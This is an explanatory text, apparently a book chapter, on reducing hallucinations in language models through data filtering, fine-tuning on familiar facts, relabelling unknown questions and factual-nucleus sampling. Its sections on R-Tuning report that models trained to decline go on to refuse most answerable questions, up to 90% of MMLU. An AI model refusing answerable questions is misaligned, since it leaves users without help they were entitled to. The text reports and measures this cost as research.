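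Selecting text for its educational value does not ensure that it is accurate. A page can clearly explain a mistaken theory, and a textbook written by a language model can contain that model's errors. The filtering probably still removes many false statements, because carelessly written pages are often poor teaching material, but it also discards many accurate pages with little educational value.

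Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) defends discarding some factual text from the training data. It argues that the result of a Premier League football match on a particular day might be good training data for a very large model, but that a small model needs the space for reasoning. Discarding such text left the model with poor recall of facts. The report attributes the model's low scores on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, to its limited capacity, and suggests adding a search engine.

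Phi-4, released in December 2024, was also trained to decline questions it was unlikely to answer correctly. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI had made deliberately difficult, the pretrained model answered most questions wrongly. As the further training progressed, the model declined more of them and gave far fewer wrong answers, but it also gave fewer right ones, and its overall score fell.

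The drop in the score follows partly from how SimpleQA combines its results. The score is the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers out of all questions, and correct answers out of the questions attempted. Suppose that a model answers all of 1,000 questions and gets 70 right. Both shares are 7%, and so is the score. After training it declines 800 questions, gets 30 right and 170 wrong. It is now correct on 3% of all questions and 15% of those it attempts, which gives

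$$\frac{2 \times 0.03 \times 0.15}{0.03 + 0.15} = 0.05$$

or 5%. The score has dropped by two points although wrong answers have fallen from 930 to 170. Under a rule that took away a point for each error, as Kalai and colleagues recommend in principle, the second model would do far better. In this example the user loses 40 right answers and is spared 760 wrong ones, and most people who rely on the answers would accept that exchange. It doesn't give the model any of the facts it lacks.

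### Removing true facts to remember more

The argument about football results holds only if facts compete for space in a model. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li that models can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 110 million parameters could store about 220 million bits, or less than 30 megabytes, while the text of the English Wikipedia takes up many gigabytes. The paper also cites evidence that common facts can make related rare ones harder to recall.

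A model that trains on more facts than it can store could end up answering fewer questions correctly. Suppose a model can store 1,000 bits and each fact is a choice among 1,024 equally likely answers, which takes 10 bits to record. The model can store 100 facts exactly. If it trains on 200 facts and divides its memory evenly among them, each gets 5 bits, enough to narrow 1,024 answers down to 32. A guess among 32 is right about 3% of the time, so the model answers only about six of the 200 correctly. The extra facts would do no harm if the model could store 100 facts in full and ignore the others.

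*The Cost of Compression* (2026) finds that, in this kind of case, limited memory alone does not make extra data harmful overall. Adding facts leaves less memory for each one and can make the model less accurate on it, but the model also covers more facts. Total error rises only if something else goes wrong, such as memory being forced to split evenly between facts or facts interfering with one another. Structured facts also take less memory, because one stored fact can answer several questions if the model can derive the others from it. This gives some support to Phi's preference for text that teaches reasoning rather than text that reports match results, which can't be derived from one another.

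Experiments suggest that ordinary training wastes some of a model's capacity to store facts. Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026), in *Cram Less to Fit More*, found that when the training facts contain more information than a model can hold, its accuracy on facts falls below what its capacity would allow. The shortfall is worse when a few facts appear very often and most appear rarely, as is normal in real text.

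*Cram Less to Fit More* proposes pruning facts from the training data. Like the loss truncation used on headlines, its method relies on the model's own training loss, but it uses the loss to find facts that take up space without being learnable, whether or not they are true. It skips those facts and gives more weight to rarer ones that the model can learn. A summary of the paper for general readers compares this to working within a "memory budget".

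Pruning the training set raised accuracy to the capacity limit on partly artificial data made of facts that a model could not guess. Ye and colleagues, whose work appears on Apple's machine-learning site, also trained models from scratch on Wikipedia text with the facts marked. With pruning, a model with 110 million parameters memorised 1.3 times as many facts about people, places and other entities as with standard training. They report that this model matched one with 1.3 billion parameters trained on all the text, and that general language ability did not suffer.

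The comparison also implies that, under standard training, a model with more than ten times the parameters learned only about 30% more facts, so the result partly reflects how inefficient that training was. The experiment shows that removing true statements can increase the total number of correct answers. Filtering does not provide another source for the removed facts, so a user who asks about one will still get a guess unless the model has learned to decline. It is uncertain how much a far larger model would gain, because it can store more facts and is trained on far more than Wikipedia.

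### Whether to remove falsehoods at all

A filter aimed at falsehood has to decide what is true, which pruning by training penalty does not. Ferentinos, Tubiana and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models* that the open web makes this decision very hard. People with political or financial motives write pages partly to influence what models learn, and on obscure subjects with little reliable text, those pages may be the main source. Having human fact-checkers read a whole collection is too expensive, so an automatic filter has to use signs of unreliability, such as a medical page that mostly cites minor journals.

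Signs like these produce many false alarms when most of the text is sound. The filter from the earlier arithmetic catches 80% of bad items and wrongly discards 10% of good ones. Applied to a million documents of which 2% are seriously false, it would remove 16,000 false documents and 98,000 good ones, about six good documents for each false one. The share of false documents would fall from 2% to about 0.5%, but a tenth of the accurate documents would be lost. That loss would matter most on subjects with few documents to begin with.

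Ferentinos and colleagues suggest giving doubtful pages less weight instead of deleting them, and giving authoritative sources more weight on sensitive subjects. A developer might keep one description of a common financial scam, with suitable context, and remove the thousands of copies that would make the scam seem normal. Training pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its text, so removing repetition should make the model less likely to produce a falsehood even if one copy remains.

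A small experiment by Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, illustrates the effect of over-pruning. Their filter targets machine-written text rather than falsehoods. They added eight invented facts to a small collection that was 70% repetitive or machine-written text, divided the collection into 37 pieces, and removed the pieces that looked most suspicious. They then fine-tuned a small model on the rest and tested whether it had learned the facts.

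With no pruning, the model recalled all eight facts in one version of the experiment and seven in the other. These results held until 60% of the pieces were gone. At 75%, recall fell to six and five, the number of facts left in each version, because the filter had removed most of the unwanted text and begun to delete the facts. Myakala and colleagues say the experiment cannot show whether pruning restores lost accuracy, since the unwanted text had done no measurable harm. It does show that a filter set to remove a fixed share of text will delete good text once the bad text runs out.

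Another objection to removing falsehoods is that a model may need to know them. If a user asks whether coughing stops heart attacks, a model that was never trained on the claim may be less able to reject it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports an analogous result for toxic language, from small models pretrained with different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. Up to a point, models trained on more of this text represented toxicity more distinctly in their internal activity, and methods for steering them away from toxic output worked better. Whether the same holds for falsehoods is unknown. Insults are often recognizable by their wording, but a false medical claim can look just like a true one.

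Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, propose a more controlled way to expose a model to false claims. They would collect statements that fact-checkers have rejected, store them apart from the ordinary training data, and attach a correction to each. These labelled falsehoods would make up 5–10% of the text used in fine-tuning. The model could learn the false claims and ignore the corrections, but Raza and colleagues argue that it would learn to produce refutations, because each claim is labelled as false and followed by one.

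They tried this on GPT-2 XL, an old model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 500 false statements with refutations and a small set of truthful answers to questions. The share of truthful responses to questions containing misinformation rose from about 60% to 78%, while accuracy on general questions fell from 85% to 84%. The paper describes the gain as nearly 30% in absolute terms, but it is 18 percentage points, a relative gain of 30%. When asked about the health benefits of drinking bleach, the original model listed some, while the fine-tuned model answered that there were none and that bleach is poisonous.

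The experiment compared the model before and after fine-tuning, so it can't separate the effect of the labelled falsehoods from that of the truthful answers mixed in with them. Many of the remaining failures were overly cautious refusals, and Raza and colleagues warn that a model trained this way might also reject true claims that resemble the false ones. New rumours would require more training. A developer could combine this method with filtering by removing the unlabelled copies of a myth from the pretraining data and adding a few corrected ones later, but the experiment did not test this.

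## Removing unfamiliar facts from fine-tuning data

The filters described so far remove text that is false, is unsupported by its source, or would take up too much of a small model's capacity. Fine-tuning on a true statement can also lead a model to give more false answers if the statement contains a fact that the model didn't learn in pretraining. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested this in a 2023 talk, and several groups have since tested it.

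Suppose a fine-tuning example pairs the question "Where is Benedict located?" with the answer "Hubbard County", but the pretrained model has stored no link between the two. Training raises the probability of "Hubbard County" anyway. Such an example teaches the model a general habit of responding to unfamiliar names with specific, plausible places. After enough such examples, the model answers whether or not it has stored the fact. An example whose answer the model already knows, such as "Where is Paris located?", trains it to retrieve stored facts.

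### Sorting facts by what a model already knows

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. The model had to answer short questions from memory. The questions were built from Wikidata, a public database, and covered 12 kinds of fact, such as birthplaces, spouses and capitals.

To find out what the model knew, the researchers asked it each question with ten different prompts, each containing four solved examples. For every prompt they collected one greedy answer and 16 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5. They then sorted the questions into four categories:

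| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always right | Not needed | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes right | Not needed | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) |
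| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

The "Unknown" label was mostly accurate. The model never answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly, regardless of the fine-tuning data.

### How new facts affect old ones

Gekhman and colleagues built training sets of equal size and varied the share of Unknown questions from none to all. They trained the model for 50 epochs (passes through the data), by which point it answered every training question correctly. The test questions were about other people and places, so memorising the training answers could not help. They counted a hallucination whenever the model failed a question it could answer before fine-tuning, and did not separate facts the model had lost from facts it still stored but no longer retrieved.

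The model learned Unknown examples much more slowly than known ones. Its test accuracy typically peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the Unknown ones. After that, accuracy fell as it learned more of the Unknown ones. A simple formula fitted the results well:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{kn}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{unk}}{|D|}$$

Here *N*<sub>kn</sub> and *N*<sub>unk</sub> are the numbers of known and Unknown examples the model has learned, and |*D*| is the size of the training set. If half the set is Unknown, the formula predicts a score of about 40.6% for a model that has learned only the known half and about 36.4% for one that has learned everything. The measured scores were 43.0% at the peak and 38.8% at the end, so the formula is a little low but predicts the size of the drop correctly. Learning unfamiliar facts also made the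 model worse at recalling kinds of fact that were absent from the training set. For example, learning unfamiliar locations could make it worse at naming founders.

Filtering out the Unknown examples made almost no difference if training stopped at the peak. After 50 epochs it helped, especially when the original set had contained more of them. The filter therefore mainly protects against training for too long, and stopping early gives much the same protection without sorting the examples. Early stopping is harder to apply to a chatbot, though, because its fine-tuning data cover many tasks, and each may have a different best stopping point.

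Filtering could go further and keep only the facts that the model knows best. Gekhman and colleagues tried this by training on 6,142 examples from one category at a time. The table gives accuracy on all test questions and on two of the categories.

| Training examples | All questions, at the peak | MaybeKnown questions, at the peak | All questions, after 50 epochs | HighlyKnown questions, after 50 epochs |
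|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 60.1% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 69.9% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 59.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 52.9% | 25.8% | 55.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 67.6% | 41.8% | 95.5% |

Training on MaybeKnown facts worked best, probably because a model trained only on HighlyKnown facts gets no practice at retrieving facts it has stored less firmly. The natural mixture did equally well at its peak, so some MaybeKnown examples seem to be enough, but its accuracy fell more with further training. The model in the Unknown row memorised all 6,142 new facts, and its accuracy on the questions it had known best fell from 95.6% at the peak to 55.8%.

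### Why the damage spreads

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied what a model does with questions it can't answer. Their hypothesis is that during fine-tuning the model finds a single "blind guess" that works as well as possible across all the unfamiliar examples, and falls back on it later. In symbols, the guess is the distribution

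$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in D_{\text{unf}}} L(P, s_i)$$

where *D*<sub>unf</sub> is the set of unfamiliar examples, *s*<sub>i</sub> the desired response to each, and *L* the training penalty. With ordinary fine-tuning, this distribution is simply how often each response occurs among the unfamiliar examples.

They tested this on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. For a multiple-choice test, they chose training questions so that the right answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C, while the right answers to familiar ones were spread evenly over A to D. On new questions, the model answered correctly more often when the material was familiar. As questions became less familiar, its answers moved closer to half B and half C.

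That explanation accounts for guessing on unfamiliar questions, but not for new errors on familiar ones. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) proposes an explanation based on attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. In "What sport does Patrick Edema play?", the model can use the name to retrieve the stored fact or use only the word "sport" to guess a common sport. If the fact is weakly stored, relying on "sport" is an easier way to reduce the penalty during training. Ghosal and colleagues proved that, in a simplified one-layer model, training on such an example reduces attention to the name in every question of the same kind. Training on a well-stored fact has the opposite effect.

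The main test used training questions about countries, sports and occupations whose answers were all "USA", "soccer" or "actor". Two training sets had the same mix of answers, but one covered well-known subjects and the other obscure ones. None of the three answers was right for any test question, so a model that had learned to give the usual answer would fail. Accuracy was 44.5% after training on well-known subjects and 37.4% after training on obscure ones. The model trained on obscure subjects also attended less to names, as the theory predicts.

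The gap was small for the most famous test subjects and grew as the researchers included less famous ones. Training on famous people therefore gave the best results on questions about obscure people. On multiple-choice history questions, the Llama model scored 61.4% after training on the more familiar half of the data, 58.8% after training on all of it and 55.6% after training on the less familiar half. This need not conflict with the poor results for HighlyKnown facts, because half of a data set is a broad selection, close in size to the HighlyKnown and MaybeKnown facts combined, which made up 47% of the questions that Gekhman and colleagues sorted.

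*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) finds that learning new facts weakens a model's attention to the key names in a question. Adding a few known facts late in training restored much of that attention, which suggests developers may not have to remove every unfamiliar example.

### Longer answers and helpfulness

A chatbot's fine-tuning data consist mostly of longer responses, which can mix familiar and unfamiliar facts. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) had the pretrained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 write biographies. When the model could look up documents, 55.4% of the facts it wrote were correct, compared with 39.1% when it wrote from memory. The researchers then fine-tuned one copy of the model on biographies written with documents and another on biographies written from memory. The copy trained on the more accurate biographies was less accurate,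 with 35.7% of its facts correct, compared with 37.9% for the other copy.

The difference was much larger with preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. Accuracy fell to 23.5% when the model wrote the better response using documents and the worse one from memory. It rose to 41.6% when the model wrote both from memory and a fact-checking program chose between them.

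The full FLAME method applies this to general instructions, using the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. A model first identifies which of 3,200 instructions with human-written responses call for facts. FLAME replaces the human responses to those instructions with the pretrained model's own, and keeps the human responses to other requests, such as a story about a pig who goes to the moon. The later preference training also includes pairs chosen for factual accuracy.

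| Training of the 70-billion model | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% |
| FLAME fine-tuning | 19.9 | 19.5 | 49.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning and preference training | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% |
| FLAME fine-tuning and preference training | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9% |

Fine-tuning alone removed about seven wrong facts and one correct fact per biography. After both stages, the FLAME biographies contained more correct facts than the ordinary ones and about 9% fewer claims in total. Helpfulness did not decline, as an automatic judge based on GPT-4 rated the FLAME model's responses above the ordinary model's 51.2% of the time. When Lin and colleagues replaced all the human responses in the fine-tuning data, including those to creative requests, the resulting model's responses were rated above those from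 ordinary fine-tuning 48.1% of the time.

Ordinary preference training made responses to general instructions 64% longer and biographies 22% longer. Adding the preference pairs chosen for accuracy left the general responses just as long but limited the growth in biographies to 14%. The model still gave full biographies of well-known people and cut detail mainly for obscure ones. Even so, more than half the facts in the final biographies were wrong, so training on unfamiliar text explains only a small part of the problem.

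### Newer and larger models

The main experiments used models from 2023, but the same effect also appears in later work. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) uses a design similar to that of Gekhman and colleagues. Accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned new facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the researchers left the new facts out.

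In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of keeping fine-tuning responses within a model's knowledge. They used two recent open models, Qwen 3 with 4 billion parameters and OLMo 3 with 7 billion. The most effective approach was a new method that rewrites each response to keep only the claims the pretrained model can recall consistently. It reduced factual errors while largely preserving general abilities.

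There is less evidence on larger models. FLAME shows a gain on a 70-billion-parameter model, but that model is from 2023. A larger model stores more facts, so fewer examples in a given data set should be unfamiliar to it. It is less certain whether each unfamiliar example does as much harm as it would to a smaller model.

### What the filter gives up

Removing unfamiliar facts also removes everything new that the data could have taught the model. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own product manuals may want exactly those facts, but fine-tuning is a poor way to add them. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) finds that training a model on new individuals quickly damages its knowledge of earlier ones and teaches it the new facts more slowly. Mixing old facts into the data only partly prevents this damage. The company might do better to supply the manuals with each question, or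 to continue pretraining on a much larger body of text.

The right filter also depends on the model. Data selected for a large model may still contain many facts that a small one lacks, and a fact that is MaybeKnown to one model can be HighlyKnown to another. Developers therefore need to sort the data again for each new model. Gekhman and colleagues generated more than 15 million answers to sort one collection of short questions. According to them, Meta nevertheless applied the general idea to Llama 3 by aligning its fine-tuning examples with what the model had learned in pretraining.

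### Relabelling unfamiliar questions

Filtered data contain no examples of what to do when the model lacks an answer. An alternative is to keep the unfamiliar questions and change their answers to "I don't know", much as Microsoft trained Phi-4 to decline. If Kang and colleagues are right about the blind guess, this should make "I don't know" the model's default answer to unfamiliar questions. It did in their experiment, but when they instead gave the same number of "I don't know" answers to randomly chosen questions, the model declined familiar and unfamiliar questions equally often.

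In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) developed two versions of this approach. The main one keeps the correct answer in every training example and adds "I am sure" if the pretrained model got the question right, or "I am unsure" if it got it wrong. The other replaces the answer to each missed question with an expression of uncertainty. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) calls R-Tuning broadly adopted and uses the name for the replacement version.

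Papers usually report accuracy only on the questions that a model chooses to answer, which hides how many correct answers are lost when it declines. The table converts the published results into shares of all questions. The first two rows come from Gekhman and colleagues, at peak accuracy with half the training examples Unknown. The rest come from Zhang and colleagues, who used the first generation of Llama models on ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

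| Test and training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata questions, ordinary answers | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| Wikidata questions, relabelled | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| ParaRel, 13 billion parameters, ordinary answers | 66.5% | 33.5% | 0% |
| ParaRel, 13 billion parameters, relabelled | 38.3% | 5.7% | 56.0% |
| MMLU, 7 billion parameters, ordinary answers | 33.3% | 66.7% | 0% |
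| MMLU, 7 billion parameters, relabelled | 4.4% | 5.1% | 90.4% |

On the Wikidata questions, relabelling prevented about five wrong answers for each right answer lost. On ParaRel the ratio was about one to one, and on MMLU the model trained on relabelled data declined to answer nearly every question.

The way Zhang and colleagues identified unknown questions may explain much of the difference. They gave the pretrained model one attempt at each question, whereas Gekhman and colleagues labelled a question Unknown only after 170 failures. The pretrained Llama model got 41.5% of the ParaRel test questions right, but ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 66.5%, so the model could probably have learned to answer many of the questions relabelled as unknown. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) identifies this as one of two causes of excessive refusal. The other is that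 one question can be labelled with a real answer and a very similar one with "I don't know".

The main version of R-Tuning avoids some of this loss because the model still gives an answer when it expresses doubt, and the user can decide whether to rely on that answer. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the confidence scores separated right from wrong answers better than those from ordinary fine-tuning. The 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the same model with ordinary fine-tuning on ParaRel questions from subjects outside its training data.

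Zhang and colleagues describe refusal as a skill that carries over to new tasks. Their 13-billion-parameter model declined 98% of questions about invented things, such as the lifespan of a creature called the Leogoteo, compared with 2% after ordinary fine-tuning. But that test contains only unanswerable questions, so a model that declined everything would get a perfect score.

Refusal can also depend on the wording of the prompt. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers trained a model with rewards instead of relabelled examples, and half the training prompts included an instruction to respond "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. Without this instruction in the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. The researchers recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt, the text that a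 chatbot receives before each conversation.

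## Factual-nucleus sampling: less randomness later in each sentence

Fine-tuning changes the probabilities a model assigns to tokens, but a developer can also leave those probabilities alone and change how the program samples from them. Greedy decoding removes all the randomness. That may suit a short answer, but longer text often becomes repetitive, as Holtzman and colleagues measured in 2019.

The researchers had GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with about 770 million parameters, write 5,000 continuations of web pages, each up to 200 tokens long. Under greedy decoding, 73.7% of the continuations ended in a loop, meaning the same phrase at least three times in a row. The rate was 0.3% for text written by people and 0.4% for top-p sampling with *p* at 0.95. Sampling with less randomness, at a temperature of 0.7 and with a limit of 40 candidate tokens, raised the rate to 8.9%.

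Loops form because the model gives a phrase a higher probability each time it recurs. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it rarely escapes a loop, whereas random sampling usually does. Greedy text is also far more predictable than human writing. Its *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step, was 1.5, compared with 12.4 for human text and 13.1 for top-p sampling. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that people avoid stating the obvious, so the most probable continuation is seldom what a person would write. Top-p sampling, which they proposed to fix these problems, adds randomness at every step, including the steps that generate factual statements.

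### Measuring facts in open-ended text

Lee, Ping and colleagues measured how much that randomness reduces accuracy in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (2022). They built FactualityPrompts, a test with 16,000 opening sentences, half true and half false. A model continues each sentence, and a program checks the continuation against Wikipedia, skipping text that makes no factual claim, such as opinions.

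The test measures factuality in two ways. *Named-entity error* is the share of names, places, dates and similar items in the generated text that do not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. The *entailment ratio* is the share of continuations that an entailment classifier labels as following from the most similar sentences in Wikipedia. It is stricter, because a claim that those sentences neither support nor contradict counts as a failure.

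Both measures can be wrong. The name measure counts a correct name as an error if the article omits it, and it does not detect a false sentence that combines two names from the article. On 200 continuations, the scores correlated strongly with one researcher's judgements (0.81 for entailment and −0.77 for names), but only moderately with the majority vote of that researcher and two crowd workers (0.47 and −0.46).

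Lee and colleagues measured diversity by generating ten continuations of each prompt and dividing the number of distinct four-word sequences by the length of the text. Greedy decoding produces the same continuation all ten times, so its score can't exceed about 0.1. They measured repetition with the same kind of loop count as Holtzman and colleagues. The table gives results for true prompts and models with only pretraining, with *p* at 0.9 for top-p sampling.

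| Parameters | Named-entity error, top-p | Named-entity error, greedy | Entailment ratio, top-p | Entailment ratio, greedy | Loops, top-p | Loops, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 63.7% | 48.6% | 0.9% | 8.4% | 0.6% | 59.1% |
| 1.3 billion | 52.4% | 39.9% | 2.9% | 12.9% | 0.2% | 33.1% |
| 8.3 billion | 40.6% | 28.1% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 0.1% | 19.4% |
| 530 billion | 33.3% | 20.9% | 11.8% | 31.9% | 0.1% | 15.9% |

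Greedy decoding lowered named-entity error by 12 to 15 percentage points compared with top-p sampling at every model size. The 8.3-billion-parameter model with greedy decoding had a lower error rate than the 530-billion-parameter model with top-p sampling. False prompts raised the largest model's error by about seven points under either method.

Larger models did better on this test, whereas larger versions of GPT-3 had done worse on TruthfulQA. Lee and colleagues think the results differ because TruthfulQA tests misconceptions, while their own test mostly concerns specific facts, which large models recall well.

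The greedy text was still often useless. After a sentence about lung cancer, the largest model repeated one estimate of the year's diagnoses until it reached the length limit. After the false prompt "Cancer can be prevented by drinking too much alcohol", it added that eating too much red meat prevents cancer, then too much sugar, then too much fat. The model also mixed up similar people, an error that lower randomness can't correct. It attributed the novel behind the film *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman instead of Nicholas Sparks, who writes similar fiction.

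### How the method lowers *p*

Lee and colleagues suspected that randomness does more harm late in a sentence than early. The words "Samuel Witwer's father is" are not yet false, and many sentences could begin that way. The model's ending, "a Lutheran minister", made the sentence false. Their method, *factual-nucleus sampling*, therefore starts each sentence with a high *p* and lowers it at every token:

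$$p_t = \max\{\omega,\; p \times \lambda^{t-1}\}$$

Here *t* is the token's position in the sentence, *p* the starting value, λ the decay factor and ω a floor below which the value cannot fall. After a full stop, *t* goes back to 1. With *p* at 0.9 and ω at 0.3, two of the decay factors in the paper give these values:

| Token in the sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
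| λ = 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The slower decay reaches the floor at the twelfth token. Suppose that a model using it continues "The capital of Australia is", that each word is one token, and that Canberra has a probability of 0.5 and Sydney 0.4. The city is the sixth token, where *p* is 0.53. Canberra's 0.5 falls short of that, so Sydney stays in the set and has a 44% chance of being chosen. In "The capital city of Australia is", the city is the seventh token and *p* has dropped to 0.48, so only Canberra remains, even if the model is no surer of the answer.

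Position is thus only a rough guide to where the facts are. "Nicholas Sparks wrote *The Best of Me*" puts the important name first, when *p* is at its highest. The last words of a sentence in a story may state no fact, so the method makes them less varied without making them more accurate. Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024) add in *REAL Sampling* that the assumption that randomness does more harm later in a sentence may not hold in other languages. Lee and colleagues also used full stops to detect new sentences, so an abbreviation such as "Dr." could reset *p* to its highest value just before a name.

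### What it gained and lost

Lee and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time to the 1.3-billion-parameter model. These results are for true prompts, with λ at 0.9 wherever there is decay.

| Decoding | Named-entity error | Entailment ratio | Diversity | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p at 0.9 | 52.4% | 2.9% | 0.88 | 0.2% |
| With decay | 41.1% | 10.8% | 0.43 | 30.7% |
| With decay and reset | 41.5% | 10.3% | 0.52 | 10.3% |
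| With decay, reset and a floor of 0.3 | 42.1% | 10.1% | 0.55 | 7.1% |
| With decay, reset and a floor of 0.7 | 46.2% | 5.0% | 0.78 | 1.2% |
| Greedy | 39.9% | 12.9% | 0.05 | 33.1% |

Decay alone produced almost as many loops as greedy decoding, because *p* stayed low for the rest of the text. Resetting *p* at each sentence removed two-thirds of the loops and hardly affected accuracy. With a floor of 0.3, the full method reduced named-entity error about four-fifths as much as greedy decoding did, and reduced diversity about two-fifths as much. A floor of 0.7 kept diversity close to the 0.77 that the researchers measured for Wikipedia articles, but lost about half the gain in accuracy.

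Ordinary top-p sampling with a smaller *p* also reduces randomness, so it is the fairer comparison. Lee and colleagues tried values of *p* from 0.9 down to 0.3, and factual-nucleus sampling always had lower named-entity error at equal diversity. For this model, then, error depended on where in the sentence the randomness fell as well as how much there was.

The researchers also changed the training, which had a larger effect. Training the model further on Wikipedia alone did not reduce its named-entity error, although the text was almost entirely factual. They suspected that the model was learning facts without learning whom or what they were about. For example, when training splits an article into pieces, "He previously served as a U.S. senator" may land in a different piece from the senator's name. They therefore put the article's title in front of every sentence. They also counted the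 training penalty only for the second half of each sentence, where they expected most of the factual content.

| Model and training | Decoding | Named-entity error | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, original | Top-p | 52.4% | 0.88 |
| 1.3 billion, plain Wikipedia | Top-p | 52.5% | 0.85 |
| 1.3 billion, both changes | Top-p | 31.6% | 0.81 |
| 1.3 billion, both changes | Factual-nucleus | 23.6% | 0.38 |
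| 530 billion, original | Top-p | 33.3% | 0.90 |
| 530 billion, both changes | Top-p | 18.3% | 0.68 |
| 530 billion, both changes | Factual-nucleus | 14.5% | 0.33 |

On the smaller model, the new training lowered the error by 21 points and diversity by 0.07, whereas factual-nucleus sampling on the original model lowered the error by 10 points and diversity by 0.33. For the largest model, adding factual-nucleus sampling to the new training lowered the error by another four points and halved diversity. Some of the gain from training may be specific to this test, because the test counts names missing from Wikipedia articles and the model had just trained on Wikipedia articles labelled with their titles.

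### Using the model's confidence

A sampling rule could depend on the next-token probabilities instead of a token count. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Dawn After the Dark*, tested such a rule, which they call greedy-nucleus sampling. It measures the *entropy* of the probabilities, which is low when one token dominates and high when the probabilities are spread out. If the entropy is below a chosen threshold, the program takes the most probable token; otherwise it uses top-p sampling.

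This rule keeps the randomness where the model is least certain. If Canberra has a probability of 0.98 and two other cities have 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.11. If the three probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, it is 0.94. With a threshold of 0.5, the rule would remove the 2% risk of error in the first case but continue sampling in the second, where the model could still pick Sydney. This preserves variety where many continuations are good, but it also allows guessing about facts.

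Li and colleagues compared the rule with factual-nucleus sampling on Llama 2-Chat, an instruction-trained model with 7 billion parameters. The model answered 1,000 questions from five fields. The questions were chosen partly because ChatGPT's answers to them varied. GPT-4 split each response into factual statements and judged whether each was true. The table shows the average share of false statements per response.

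| Decoding | Biomedicine | Finance | Science | Education | Open domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 26.7% | 24.6% | 14.1% | 27.7% | 33.2% |
| Top-p | 34.5% | 21.3% | 13.1% | 25.5% | 30.7% |
| Greedy-nucleus | 25.8% | 25.5% | 14.3% | 28.8% | 36.2% |
| Factual-nucleus | 29.1% | 24.5% | 11.3% | 26.6% | 32.2% |

The paper gives two figures for top-p sampling in science, 13.1% and 15.1%. Plain top-p had the lowest rate in three of the five fields. Averaged over all five, the methods' rates ranged only from 24.7% for factual-nucleus sampling to 26.1% for greedy-nucleus sampling. With about 200 questions per field, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

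Greedy decoding therefore did not have the large advantage it had in the earlier experiment. One reason may be that Li and colleagues set *p* to 0.5, which leaves much less randomness to remove than 0.9 does. They also used a chat model and a different kind of question, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. They measured only false statements, so we can't tell whether either special method gave more varied text for the same accuracy.

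### Separating ignorance from open choices

After "The film's screenwriter was", the probabilities for the next word may be spread out because the model has not learned the name, and choosing randomly risks an error. They are also spread out at the start of a new sentence, but there many openings are good and randomness gives useful variety. The two distributions can look alike.

Chang and colleagues tried to tell them apart by comparing models of different sizes. A larger model tends to be more certain of a screenwriter's name, whereas no amount of knowledge settles how the next sentence should begin. REAL sampling estimates what the entropy would be for an infinitely large model, and treats any entropy above that as a sign that the actual model is guessing. It then sets

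$$\hat p = \exp\left(-\frac{e-e_\infty}{T}\right)$$

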